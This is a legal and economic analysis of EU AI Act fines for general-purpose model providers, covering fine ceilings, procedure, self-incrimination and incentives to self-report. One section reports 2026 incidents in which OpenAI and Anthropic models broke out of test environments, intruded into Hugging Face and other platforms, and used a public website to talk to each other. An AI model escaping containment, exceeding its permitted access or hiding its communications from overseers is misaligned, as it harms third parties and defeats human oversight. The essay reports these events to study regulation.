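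It is harder to judge a developer whose tests were reasonable but weaker than the best available. In its guidelines for these providers, the European Commission (2025) said it would take into account that outside model evaluators are still developing their methods, which may be inconsistent at first. A developer could therefore argue that its tests met the standard of the time, especially for dangers such as loss of control, for which no accepted method exists.

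### How large can the fine be?

The ceiling depends on the provider's total worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year:

Maximum fine = the larger of 3% × turnover and €15 million

| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million | 15% |
| €300 million | €9 million | €15 million | 5% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
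| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million | 3% |

The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the fixed limit of €15 million applies, which can be large relative to a small company's turnover. A start-up with no revenue could in theory be fined the full amount, although the Commission must keep fines proportionate.

The choice of year matters a lot for a fast-growing developer. In EU competition law, the "preceding" year is normally the one before the Commission's decision, however old the breach is. If the same rule applies here, a developer whose turnover rises from €20 billion in 2026 to €50 billion in 2027 faces a ceiling of €600 million for a decision in 2027 and €1.5 billion for one in 2028. Article 101 also does not specify whether the turnover of the "provider" includes that of a parent company, which matters for developers in large groups.

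The maximum fine is the same for all four grounds. A provider of a general-purpose AI model that hides a failed test can therefore receive as large a fine as one that never ran the test, though the Commission can decide whether to treat the concealment as worse. Elsewhere, the AI Act sets a lower maximum for misleading information. The law firm Houthoff's summary, *AI Act*, gives the limit for misleading national authorities as €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, compared with €15 million or 3% for many other breaches.

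When setting a fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and whether the amount is proportionate and appropriate. Article 101 has no formula for turning these factors into euros, a difficulty insurance supervisors also have with governance add-ons. Two developers with similar breaches could therefore receive quite different fines until the Commission has decided enough cases to show a pattern.

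The Commission must also take into account a developer's commitments, whether made during an investigation or under the Code of Practice. According to the guidelines, commitments "implemented in line with" the Code may count as a mitigating factor, depending on the circumstances, so signing the Code is not enough. A developer that followed most of the Code but ran one evaluation badly might get a smaller fine. A developer that signed and then left failed tests out of its Model Reports would have little claim to leniency, and the Commission might regard the broken promise as making the breach worse.

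Article 101 does not mention self-reporting. For most other fines under the AI Act, Article 99(7) requires authorities to consider how they learned of the breach, and in particular whether the company reported it. Under Article 101, the Commission could still lower the fine for a provider that reports its own mistake, because a proportionate fine should reflect the company's conduct as a whole, but no provision guarantees a reduction.

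### What has the Commission done in merger cases?

Merger control gives some idea of how the Commission might treat misleading answers. Companies planning a large merger must notify the Commission, which has to rely on much of what they tell it. The EU's Merger Regulation lets the Commission fine them up to 1% of turnover for intentionally or negligently giving incorrect or misleading information.

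When Facebook was buying WhatsApp in 2014, the Commission asked whether Facebook could reliably match accounts on the two services by automated means. Facebook said it could not, according to Pfeifle's *EU Commission fines Facebook 110M euros*. In August 2016, WhatsApp announced new terms of service that cast doubt on this answer. The Commission investigated and found that the matching had already been technically possible in 2014. It also found that Facebook staff had known this, as Yeni Şafak reported.

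The fine announced in the European Commission's *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover* (2017) covered two infringements. Facebook had given misleading information in its notification and again in its reply to an information request, according to BetaNews' *Facebook hit with massive fine for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover* (2017). In setting the fine, the Commission considered the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, the same factors as in Article 101. It also took Facebook's cooperation into account, according to SCL's *Facebook Fined by EU Commission*.

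In January 2017, General Electric notified the Commission of its plan to buy LM Wind Power, which makes turbine blades. General Electric said it was not developing any offshore wind turbine more powerful than its existing 6-megawatt model. Windtech International reports that information from a third party showed General Electric was offering customers a 12-megawatt turbine. In April 2019, the Commission fined General Electric €52 million for this conduct, which the Commission's *Final Report of the Hearing Officer* describes as negligent.

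General Electric had corrected the information in a second notification, and the Commission based its approval of the purchase on that notification. The fine therefore did not affect the approval, according to Offshore Wind (2019). By the same logic, the Commission could fine an AI developer for a misleading answer even if the model proved safe.

Both fines were far below the legal maximum. Facebook's revenue in 2016 was about $27.6 billion, so its fine of €110 million (about $122 million) was 0.44% of revenue for two infringements. General Electric's fine was about 0.05% of its 2018 revenue of more than $120 billion. For an AI developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the same percentages would give fines of about €90 million and €10 million, compared with a maximum of €600 million. However, two cases are weak evidence for predicting future fines, and Article 101 allows a percentage three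 times as high as the Merger Regulation does.

### Can the Commission fine earlier conduct?

The duties for providers of general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2, 2025, but lawmakers delayed the fines for a year, until the Commission's other enforcement powers also began (DLA Piper, 2025). Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and even then the Commission does not expect them to retrain an old model if this is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden.

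The European Commission's guidelines state that the duties were already binding in the year before the Commission could impose fines, and that from August 2, 2026 it will use fines against providers "who are not fully compliant on that date". If a developer submitted a Model Report in February 2026 that left out a failed test, and still has not corrected it, the Commission can fine the developer because the breach has continued into the period when fines are available. It is less clear whether the months before August count toward the duration of the breach.

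If the developer corrected the report in May 2026, it is unclear whether the Commission could still fine it. The Commission could argue that the omission was already illegal and that it normally has five years to impose a fine. The developer could reply that Article 101 did not yet apply. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids a heavier penalty than the one applicable at the time of an offense, and the EU courts apply this principle to competition fines as well as criminal penalties. The developer has the better argument, because the Commission could not have fined it in May 2026. The guidelines also focus on providers still in breach in August, although the Commission notes that they are not legally binding.

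### From preliminary findings to the court

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings. Under Regulation 2026/1755, the developer then has at least 21 days to submit written observations of up to 50 pages, plus annexes of evidence. The Commission can ignore information that arrives late, but the developer can ask for an extension before the deadline. Three weeks is short if the developer has to repeat a complicated model evaluation to defend itself.

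The developer can see the Commission's file only after it receives the preliminary findings. It then gets the documents that the findings mention, though the Commission may redact business secrets. Normally only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the developer has named to the Commission can read the full file, and they cannot share its confidential contents with the developer. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold a document even from them if the harm from disclosure would outweigh the defense's need for it. Neither the developer nor these outside advisers can see the Commission's internal documents or its correspondence with the Scientific Panel.

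These rules also affect people and companies that help an investigation. Suppose a rival developer gives the Commission its own cyberattack tests to show what a careful company would have found. By volunteering documents for the proceedings, the rival agrees that the Commission may grant access to them under the same rules. The accused developer's outside experts may then read the tests in full. The experts must keep the tests confidential, but some companies may still prefer not to volunteer anything.

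A developer that volunteers documents about its own model risks having the Commission use them as evidence against it, because Regulation 2026/1755 contains no rule preventing this.

The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. If the conduct continues or recurs, the period starts only when the conduct ends. An information request, a request for access to a model, an invitation to a structured dialogue or the opening of proceedings restarts the period. The total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time when a court is reviewing the Commission's decision.

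For example, if a developer gave a misleading answer on October 1, 2026, the Commission would have until October 1, 2031 to fine it. If the Commission sent another information request about the matter on June 1, 2030, the deadline would move to June 1, 2035. Further steps could extend the deadline to October 1, 2036 at the latest. A Model Report that the developer never corrects might count as a continuing breach, in which case the five years would not have begun. Once a fine is final, the Commission has a separate period of five years to collect it, and it can restart that period too.

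The developer can challenge the fine before the EU courts, which have unlimited jurisdiction over the amount and can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### Daily penalties for some AI systems

Article 101 lets the Commission impose fines but not periodic penalty payments, which grow each day until a company complies, although it mentions such payments when it lists the factors that determine the amount. A developer that refuses to let the Commission evaluate its model therefore faces no daily penalty, but a longer refusal could justify a larger fine.

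Different rules apply to some AI systems, which are products, such as chatbots, that use a model. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, added Articles 75a to 75d to the AI Act for the systems that the AI Office supervises in addition to models. These articles generally apply to a chatbot if its maker also developed the underlying model, while Article 101 applies to the model itself.

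| | Models (Article 101) | AI systems under Articles 75a to 75d |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine for most breaches | €15 million or 3% of turnover | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Maximum fine for misleading information | €15 million or 3% | €7.5 million or 1% |
| Daily penalties | No | Yes |
| Inspections of business premises | No | Yes, in the EU |
| Breaking a binding commitment | Not listed as a ground | Ground for a fine |
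| Publication of decisions | Not required | Required, with the company's name |

For these systems, the AI Office can use daily penalties to make a company answer a binding information request, submit to an inspection, correct a breach or keep a commitment. The most natural reading of the limit is 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. A company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, or about €55 million a day, could therefore have to pay up to €2.7 million a day. At the maximum rate, the total would reach €600 million after 219 days.

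The daily penalties probably cannot force a company to improve a Model Report, because Articles 75a to 75d enforce duties concerning AI systems and Article 55 concerns models. However, the AI Office might find evidence about a model while inspecting the maker of a chatbot. It may use what it collects for the purposes of the AI Act as a whole, which seems to include a case under Article 101. But an inspection must have a stated subject and purpose, so the AI Office could not use one as a pretext to search for failed model tests. It also cannot enter premises outside the EU, where many developers keep most of their staff.

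The detailed procedure was still in draft in October. According to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026), the Commission consulted until November 9 on rules on time limits and access to the file, and planned to adopt them by the end of the year. Like Regulation 2026/1755, the draft has a ten-year cap and gives outside advisers access to evidence that the company cannot see.

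### Can a developer refuse to incriminate itself?

An honest answer to an information request may prove that the developer broke the law. Neither Article 101 nor Regulation 2026/1755 specifies whether the developer can refuse to answer for that reason, but EU courts have dealt with the question in competition cases.

The leading judgment is *Orkem* (1989). The Commission suspected the French chemical company Orkem of taking part in a cartel and ordered it to answer questions. The Court of Justice held that the Commission can compel a company to provide facts and existing documents, even if these help to prove an infringement. But the Commission cannot compel answers that would amount to admitting the infringement, because it has to prove the infringement itself. The Court annulled the questions that in effect asked Orkem to admit joining an agreement to fix prices or share out sales.

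If this applied to an AI developer, the Commission could demand test results, drafts and emails, even an email ordering staff to delete a failed test. But the developer could probably refuse to say whether it concealed the test to mislead the AI Office. This protection is narrow because most evidence of concealment is in documents.

A developer that relies on *Orkem* has to refuse openly. The judgment does not protect false answers, and a developer that leaves out a document while claiming to have sent everything could be fined under ground (b). Nor does *Orkem* give developers a general reason to ignore requests. According to Mätzler, the AI Office titled its first formal requests "Simple request for information". In competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request, and Article 75a has the same rule for AI systems. But Article 91 does not make this distinction for models,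 and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with a request, so a developer would be unwise to treat the title as permission not to reply.

Individuals have a stronger right to silence than companies. In *DB v Consob* (2021), the Italian financial markets supervisor Consob fined a man for insider dealing. It also fined him €50,000 for failing to cooperate, because he repeatedly postponed a hearing and then declined to answer questions. The Court of Justice declined to apply the narrower rule for companies to individuals. It held that authorities cannot penalize a person for refusing to give answers that could establish his own liability for an offense carrying criminal penalties, or administrative penalties of a criminal nature. The right does not excuse refusing to attend a hearing or using delaying tactics.

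*DB v Consob* will seldom help an AI developer, because the Commission addresses information requests and fines under Article 101 to the provider, which is almost always a company. An engineer who deleted a test faces no fine from the Commission, though he might have a right to silence if national criminal law also covered his conduct. The judgment matters more in insurance, where some national supervisors can fine directors personally. A director under investigation for misleading the supervisor about an ORSA might be able to stay silent about his own part, but the insurer would still have to hand over the drafts.

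## What happened to OpenAI and Anthropic after they disclosed their 2026 incidents?

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission that their models had left test environments and entered the systems of outside organizations. The AI Office later sent both companies information requests about the incidents, and in December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against them. As of December 6, the Commission had neither opened proceedings nor fined either company. These are the first cases under the AI Act to show how the Commission treats developers that report their own incidents.

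### Who told whom?

In OpenAI's case, the victim went public first. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI said models it was testing had caused the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026), an AI-generated summary dated July 28, lists four more platforms as victims.

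Later in July, Anthropic disclosed the three incidents it had found in its own test transcripts, and it found the fourth in August.

OpenAI and Anthropic apparently each informed the Commission directly before their incidents became public. A Commission official told reporters this on July 31, according to an unsigned article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. Better sources support the account in OpenAI's case. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face breach, and *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) says the same.

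The EU therefore does not seem to have learned of OpenAI's role from a company blog post, though members of the European Parliament may well have, because incident reports go to the AI Office and not to them. None of these accounts gives the date of OpenAI's report, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company met the Code of Practice's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. It is also unclear whether Anthropic filed a formal incident report or only informed the Commission in another way.

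OpenAI did not report every incident. On September 11, independent security researchers revealed that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not submitted a formal report. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, but it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws.

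Sources disagree about whether OpenAI told the AI Office about another incident, in which its agents used a German-language website as a forum for talking to each other. Euractiv reported that it did not. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, writes that it did, and that the Commission's spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed the filing on September 7. Both accounts draw on the same Commission warning that incident reporting is "not just a tick-box". Euractiv is probably right, since it had covered the warning itself and still stood by its account on September 18, after further contact with the Commission. Hennis, a consultant, may have mistaken a remark about the Hugging Face report for one about the website.

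Even if OpenAI stayed silent about the website, it did not necessarily break the law. Hennis finds it hard to fit the website into the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, because nobody died and no infrastructure failed. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be interpreting the reporting duty rather narrowly. Bastians and Scientific Panel member Herbosch conclude that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach, but that developers may not have to report future incidents.

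The Code of Practice partly fills this gap. Signatories such as OpenAI and Anthropic must consider near misses as well as serious incidents when they decide whether to reassess their safety framework or update a Model Report. The AI Office might learn of a near miss months later from an updated Model Report, even if the developer never filed an incident report. The Code also states that "reporting of a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing". This should make a company's lawyers less afraid of reporting, but it doesn't stop the Commission from investigating what the company reports.

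### What did the Commission do?

The Commission first used its new powers on August 24, when the AI Office sent information requests. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, described the Commission's supervision until then as very cooperative.

In an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the Commission had asked developers how they prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. In October, she added that the requests also covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*).

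Some developers received no such request because, Virkkunen explained, the Commission had been in very close dialogue with them in the preceding months. She did not name the companies in either group. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately respond when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them.

The AI Office also asked more than 30 developers how they comply with EU copyright rules. These developers had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. MLex (2026) mentions only one set of requests to more than 30 companies, but the figure seems to refer to the copyright requests. According to Euractiv, if a company does not answer, the Commission can send another request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too.

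Companies could apparently avoid a formal request about security or copyright by cooperating informally. This gives developers a modest reason to talk to the AI Office early.

On October 14, Euronews reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests about the summer's incidents, according to a summary of the report in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

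It was not certain at first that these requests were new, because Virkkunen's speech in Dublin that day named no companies and mentioned requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring, which were the subjects of the August requests. A later announcement, the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, confirms that the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about "recent loss-of-control incidents". It adds that the Scientific Panel contributed questions after its special meeting on October 9. The AI Office therefore probably sent the first of these requests between October 9 and 14, although it may have sent some of the panel's questions later.

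The AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about all instances in which their models had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and their safety and security practices. Because the question covered all instances, the companies could not answer truthfully by describing only the incidents they had already disclosed. If OpenAI had omitted the RubyGems incident from its earlier documents, for example, it now had to decide whether the incident counted as a breach of containment.

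According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the panel's experts warned Virkkunen that many incidents might be going unreported and that leading developers were building ever more powerful models with inadequate cybersecurity and safety practices.

On December 4, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against both companies could begin that month or in January, citing people familiar with the matter. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had only sent information requests and was assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Opening proceedings would not mean that the Commission had found a breach.

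### Does the AI Act cover models in testing?

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. Because both companies' models escaped during tests, lawyers disagree about whether the Commission can punish anyone for the incidents.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" does not apply to development and testing. In his view, lawmakers did not foresee agents escaping during tests, and it would be a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes. This argument closely follows the Act's text, which defines making a model available as supplying it in the course of a commercial activity. A company whose model escapes has not supplied it to anyone.

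The exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, carried out to gather data. An accident during a test that should have stayed inside a closed environment does not fit this definition well, so the exclusion may not apply to the companies.

Those who think the Act applies have offered several arguments, and they differ in how many incidents they would cover.

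The Commission told MLex in September that internal use of a model, including testing like OpenAI's and Anthropic's, might count as placing it on the market. This is the broadest argument, because most developers use new models internally before release. The argument is hard to reconcile with one of the Act's recitals, which says that a provider's duties should not apply when it uses its own model for purely internal processes, unless those processes are essential for providing a product to others or people's rights are affected. The Commission could argue that a break-in at a company with European customers affects people's rights.

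Bot Mutiny reports that an unnamed Commission official took a narrower position in October, telling Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Hugging Face breach affected customers in the EU, and the Commission compares it to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute similarly told MLex that the Act should not leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. Enforcing the Act in these cases makes good sense as policy, but the exemption depends on whether a model is on the market, not on whether it has caused harm there.

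The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, points out that one of the OpenAI models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a released product available in Europe. If it was already on sale at the time of the test, the exemption for activities before release would not cover it. The other OpenAI model was unreleased, so this argument would not apply to a breach by that model alone.

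According to Stanciuc, the people who spoke to Bloomberg said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55's reference to a model's development supports this view. OpenAI could reply that the duty concerns models on the market, and that it cannot have failed to assess an unreleased model under a law that did not yet apply to it.

The Commission's case is therefore strongest for a model that was already on sale when it escaped, and considerably weaker for one that the developer had not released. Only the EU courts can settle the question. The Commission plans to assess incidents case by case, but Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that this does not give companies legal certainty. He wants the Commission to explain its interpretation as soon as possible, and thinks lawmakers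 would have to update the Act if the exemption turned out to cover such incidents. Virkkunen considers the existing rules adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

The uncertainty also affects developers' willingness to disclose incidents. A developer with a duty to report an escape during testing commits a breach by staying silent, but if the exemption applies, the report is voluntary and may give the Commission evidence it could not otherwise have demanded. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to wait until someone else discovers the incident. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents in July without being asked, and both have since replied to the formal requests.

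### Did the companies suffer for disclosing?

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents in July, and five months later they were the two developers reported to be facing formal proceedings. This could be read as discouraging other developers from disclosing incidents. A company that never searches its test logs has no incidents to disclose, so the Commission has less reason to investigate it.

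On October 14, the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sent both companies legal demands for documents about safety incidents, according to an Axios report cited by Bot Mutiny. A legal nonprofit has also sued OpenAI in California over the Hugging Face breach, alleging that it violated the state's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. A developer deciding whether to report an incident to the AI Office therefore also has to consider that an incident that becomes public in the EU can lead to lawsuits and investigations elsewhere.

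On the other reading, the Commission pressed the companies because they had disclosed too little, so other developers should disclose more. The strongest evidence for this is that the AI Office reportedly judged the voluntary documents insufficient. OpenAI had also not formally reported the RubyGems incident, which outside researchers revealed. Hennis mentions a Reuters report that OpenAI's leadership knew about the German website for weeks before saying anything publicly. Virkkunen's statement in August that close dialogue had spared some developers a formal request also fits this reading.

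The second reading is better supported in OpenAI's case than in Anthropic's. OpenAI could hardly have kept the Hugging Face breach secret for long, because the victim was already investigating and law enforcement had been informed. It might have gained little by staying silent, so its disclosure is a poor test of whether companies benefit from candor. Anthropic searched its own records for incidents and reported them, yet it received the same kind of request and reportedly faces the same proceedings. Its voluntary documents may have had serious gaps, but the AI Office has not published what was missing from them.

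Both readings may also overstate how much disclosure mattered. A regulator has good reason to investigate when AI models break into other companies' systems, however it learns of the incident. The Commission may have turned to OpenAI and Anthropic first because their incidents were the most serious it knew about. A fair test would compare them with a developer that concealed an equally serious incident, but the Commission can only act on such a case once somebody uncovers it.

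Several pieces of evidence could help to decide between the two readings:

| Evidence | Would suggest that disclosing hurt the companies | Would suggest that disclosing too little hurt them |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to the October requests | They add little to what the companies had volunteered | They reveal incidents or failed tests that the companies already knew about and had left out |
| Grounds for opening proceedings | The Commission relies mainly on facts that the companies reported themselves | The Commission relies on late, missing or misleading reports |
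| Treatment of the two companies | Both face the same consequences, however much each had volunteered | The company that volunteered more gets milder treatment |
| Treatment of developers that disclosed no incidents | The AI Office never asks how they contain their models | The AI Office asks them too, and presses those that give thin answers |

Most of this evidence is confidential, so other developers can't see the documents that the AI Office found insufficient. They may notice only that two companies came forward and then faced an investigation. The Commission could correct this impression without revealing trade secrets, for instance by stating which kinds of information were missing and whether it gave the companies credit for reporting early.

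The developers' later behavior would show which lesson they had learned. The share of known incidents that developers reported before outsiders discovered them would be a better measure than the number of reports, which could rise simply because models became more dangerous. If developers reported 18 incidents in 2027 and outsiders uncovered another 2, the share would be 90%. If developers reported 10 in 2028 and outsiders uncovered another 10, it would fall to 50%, which would suggest that developers had become less candid. This measure would still miss incidents that developers did not report and outsiders never found.

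## When does a penalty make a firm more honest?

A penalty gives a firm a reason to report a defect if the firm would lose more, on average, by hiding it. The penalty must be larger when the firm has more to lose by reporting or when the supervisor is less likely to find a hidden defect. A developer that sees OpenAI and Anthropic under investigation after coming forward may decide that it would lose more by reporting than it had thought, and a fine that used to be large enough may then be too small.

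### The reporting condition

Suppose an AI developer finds, shortly before release, that its model can give attackers real help. If it reports this to the AI Office, it will have to strengthen its safeguards and postpone the release, at a total cost of R. For an insurer, R might be the cost of holding extra capital.

If the developer conceals the defect, the AI Office discovers it with probability p. The developer then bears R after all, plus an extra penalty F for the concealment. Reporting is at least as cheap as concealment if

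R ≤ p(R + F)

which means that

F ≥ R(1 − p) / p

This is a version of a condition from Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). In their model, a person who reports a harmful act pays r, and a person who stays silent pays s if caught, which happens with probability p. People therefore report if r ≤ ps. Here r is R, and s is R + F.

If R is €100 million and p is 0.2, F must be at least €400 million. At that minimum, concealment costs the developer an average of 0.2 × (€100 million + €400 million) = €100 million, the same as R.

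| Chance of discovery (p) | F needed if R is €100 million | F needed if R is €50 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | €100 million | €50 million |
| 0.2 | €400 million | €200 million |
| 0.1 | €900 million | €450 million |

A developer with a turnover of €20 billion faces a maximum fine of €600 million under the AI Act, so the Commission could not impose the €900 million fine in the last row. Even the maximum fine makes reporting worthwhile only if p is at least 100/700, or about 14%. Halving R would halve the required fine to €450 million, which is within the limit. The AI Office might halve R by letting the developer release the model to vetted customers while it repairs the safeguards. Doubling p from 0.1 to 0.2 would reduce the required fine even more.

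Fining the developer for the defect itself makes reporting it more expensive. If the Commission imposes a €50 million fine whether or not the developer comes forward, reporting costs €150 million, and at p = 0.2 the extra penalty for concealment must rise from €400 million to €600 million. A discount for self-reporting reduces this problem, but Kaplow and Shavell thought that real discounts were often too small. Irish and British supervisors, for example, take 30% off a fine for early settlement. A firm that got the same discount for reporting a defect, and had nothing to repair, would come forward only if it put the chance of discovery at 70% or more.

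Self-reporting appeals to supervisors mainly because it saves work. Kaplow and Shavell showed that a supervisor can deter the same conduct at lower cost by inducing offenders to report, because it no longer has to examine them. Rablen and Samuel (2021), in *Self-reporting and Market Structure*, credit Malik (1993) with a similar result. Innes (1999), in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, added that firms that report always clean up the damage where this is efficient, while silent firms do so only if the authorities catch them. This matters a lot for AI models because repairing a filter is most valuable before attackers find the gap.

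However, honest reporting does not guarantee fewer defects. Rablen and Samuel modeled an industry with a few large firms and found that self-reporting could raise or lower compliance, depending on how competitive the market was and whether audit costs grew with firm size. Society was better off in both cases, but partly because enforcement was cheaper. Supervisors should therefore not treat a rise in candid reports as proof that firms have become safer.

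### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that the firm is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about average costs. A risk-averse firm would pay extra for certainty. With R at €100 million and p at 0.2, it might report even if F were only €300 million, although concealment would cost €80 million on average.

A firm close to bankruptcy may behave in the opposite way, because it cannot lose more than it has. For a start-up worth €150 million, a €900 million penalty is no worse than a €400 million one. Its expected loss from concealment is at most p × €150 million, so it reports a €100 million defect only if p is at least two-thirds. *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) lists limited liability and bankruptcy protection among the reasons why penalties often fail to deter corporations.

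The firm may also misjudge p, its chance of being caught. If p is 0.5, a penalty of €100 million would be enough for a firm that knew this, but a firm that believes p is 0.1 would have to face a penalty of €900 million. A supervisor can easily correct this mistake by publishing how it uncovered earlier cases. That would not help with a firm that has good reason to think it won't be caught.

The chance of discovery also changes over time. By the time OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, discovery was already likely. At p = 0.9, a penalty of about €11 million is enough to make reporting worthwhile for a firm even if it costs €100 million. Kaplow and Shavell concluded that the reward for confessing should be larger when the authorities have less evidence. According to Admati and colleagues, a new policy from New York prosecutors instead lets companies that report their own fraud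 avoid prosecution and fines even if whistleblowers or the press have already exposed it, provided the companies make reasonable efforts to compensate the victims.

The calculation also assumes that a firm avoids all of R if nobody discovers the defect, but often the firm would make part of the repair anyway. If the developer would spend €70 million of the €100 million on better safeguards to protect its customers, staying silent saves it only €30 million, and at p = 0.2 the penalty needed falls from €400 million to €120 million. However, AI developers replace their models often. If the developer has withdrawn the model by the time the AI Office discovers the defect, there is nothing left to repair and it pays only F. The condition then becomes R ≤ pF, and F must be at least €500 million.

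Finally, supervisors make mistakes. If the AI Office examines half of all models and notices the defect in 40% of those it examines, p is only 0.2. It may also accuse a developer that concealed nothing. Kaplow and Shavell point out that if the penalty for concealment worked perfectly, every guilty party would report, and the only people left to punish would be innocent ones whom the authorities had misjudged. Real penalties don't work perfectly, but this is still a good reason to require evidence of concealment before imposing a very large fine, which might otherwise fall on a developer that looked hard for a risk and got the wrong answer.

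### Why a firm might prefer not to know

A firm can only report a defect it knows about, so heavy penalties for concealment may discourage it from looking. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) describes how the Coors Brewing Company in Colorado discovered, during a costly review of its own operations, that spilled beer was producing illegal ethanol emissions. Coors disclosed this, and the state sought more than $1 million in fines, although officials would never have known of the violations without the company's review.

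Pfaff and Sanchirico trace the problem to the records a firm creates when it investigates itself. Test results and internal memos make it easier for a regulator to catch the firm. In one of their examples, the regulator detects a violation 30% of the time if the firm has investigated and 15% of the time if it has not.

An example with invented amounts shows how these probabilities affect a firm's choice. A defect causes €60 million of harm and would cost €40 million to repair, and the regulator sets the fine at €200 million. A firm that has found the defect expects to pay 0.3 × €200 million = €60 million if it leaves the defect alone, so it makes the repair. But a firm that only suspects a defect expects to pay 0.15 × €200 million = €30 million if it never looks. Looking would cost it €40 million for the repair plus the cost of the search, so it doesn't look, and the public suffers harm that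 would have cost less to prevent.

The regulator could solve this by raising the fine to €400 million for firms that never looked and keeping it at €200 million for those that did. Not looking would then also cost the firm €60 million on average, and the firm would look whenever the search cost less than €20 million. But a regulator seldom knows how hard a firm looked.

Pfaff and Sanchirico therefore suggest using other facts as evidence of a search, such as disclosure, since a firm cannot truthfully report a defect it has not found. In the example, the regulator could charge €60 million for a disclosed defect and €400 million for an undisclosed one. A firm that found a defect and kept quiet would expect to pay 0.3 × €400 million = €120 million, so it would repair the defect or disclose it.

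The weakness of this scheme is that firms might disclose minor problems in the hope that the regulator will look less hard for serious ones. For example, an AI developer could report three small gaps in its filters and leave out a failed test on biological weapons.

The regulator might instead base the fine on how it detected the defect. In the example, a revealing document exposes 70% of the investigating firms that are caught, but only 20% of the non-investigating firms that are caught. If the regulator fines firms one and a third times the harm when it has such a document and eight times the harm when it does not, the expected fine equals the harm for both groups. This works if the only aim is to make firms investigate. A supervisor that also wants candor could hardly give a developer a lower fine because the supervisor had found the failed test that the developer deleted from its Model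 Report.

A third proposal, "inverse negligence", adds a fine for any defect that the firm would have repaired if it had known about it. Criminal law usually does the reverse and punishes knowledge more severely than ignorance. The rule would suit cases where a developer never tested whether its model could help with cyberattacks and could have fixed the problem with an inexpensive filter. The AI Act neither requires nor prevents this approach, since its maximum fine is the same for ignorance and concealment.

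A duty to disclose can also discourage firms from looking for defects, even when the defects carry no fine. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models companies that can pay to learn how dangerous their products are. When disclosure is voluntary, a company can withhold bad results, and consumers cannot tell whether it is hiding something or never ran the tests. Mandatory disclosure leads the company to run fewer tests, because reporting bad results would reduce its sales. Either rule can be better for society. The model covers disclosure to consumers rather than supervisors, but an AI developer that must include every failed test in its Model Report faces a similar choice about how much to test.

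Polinsky and Shavell note that the problem would disappear if the government could perfectly regulate the search. In practice, it knows too little to do so. For example, American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. A fixed list of tests for AI models would have similar gaps and soon be out of date.

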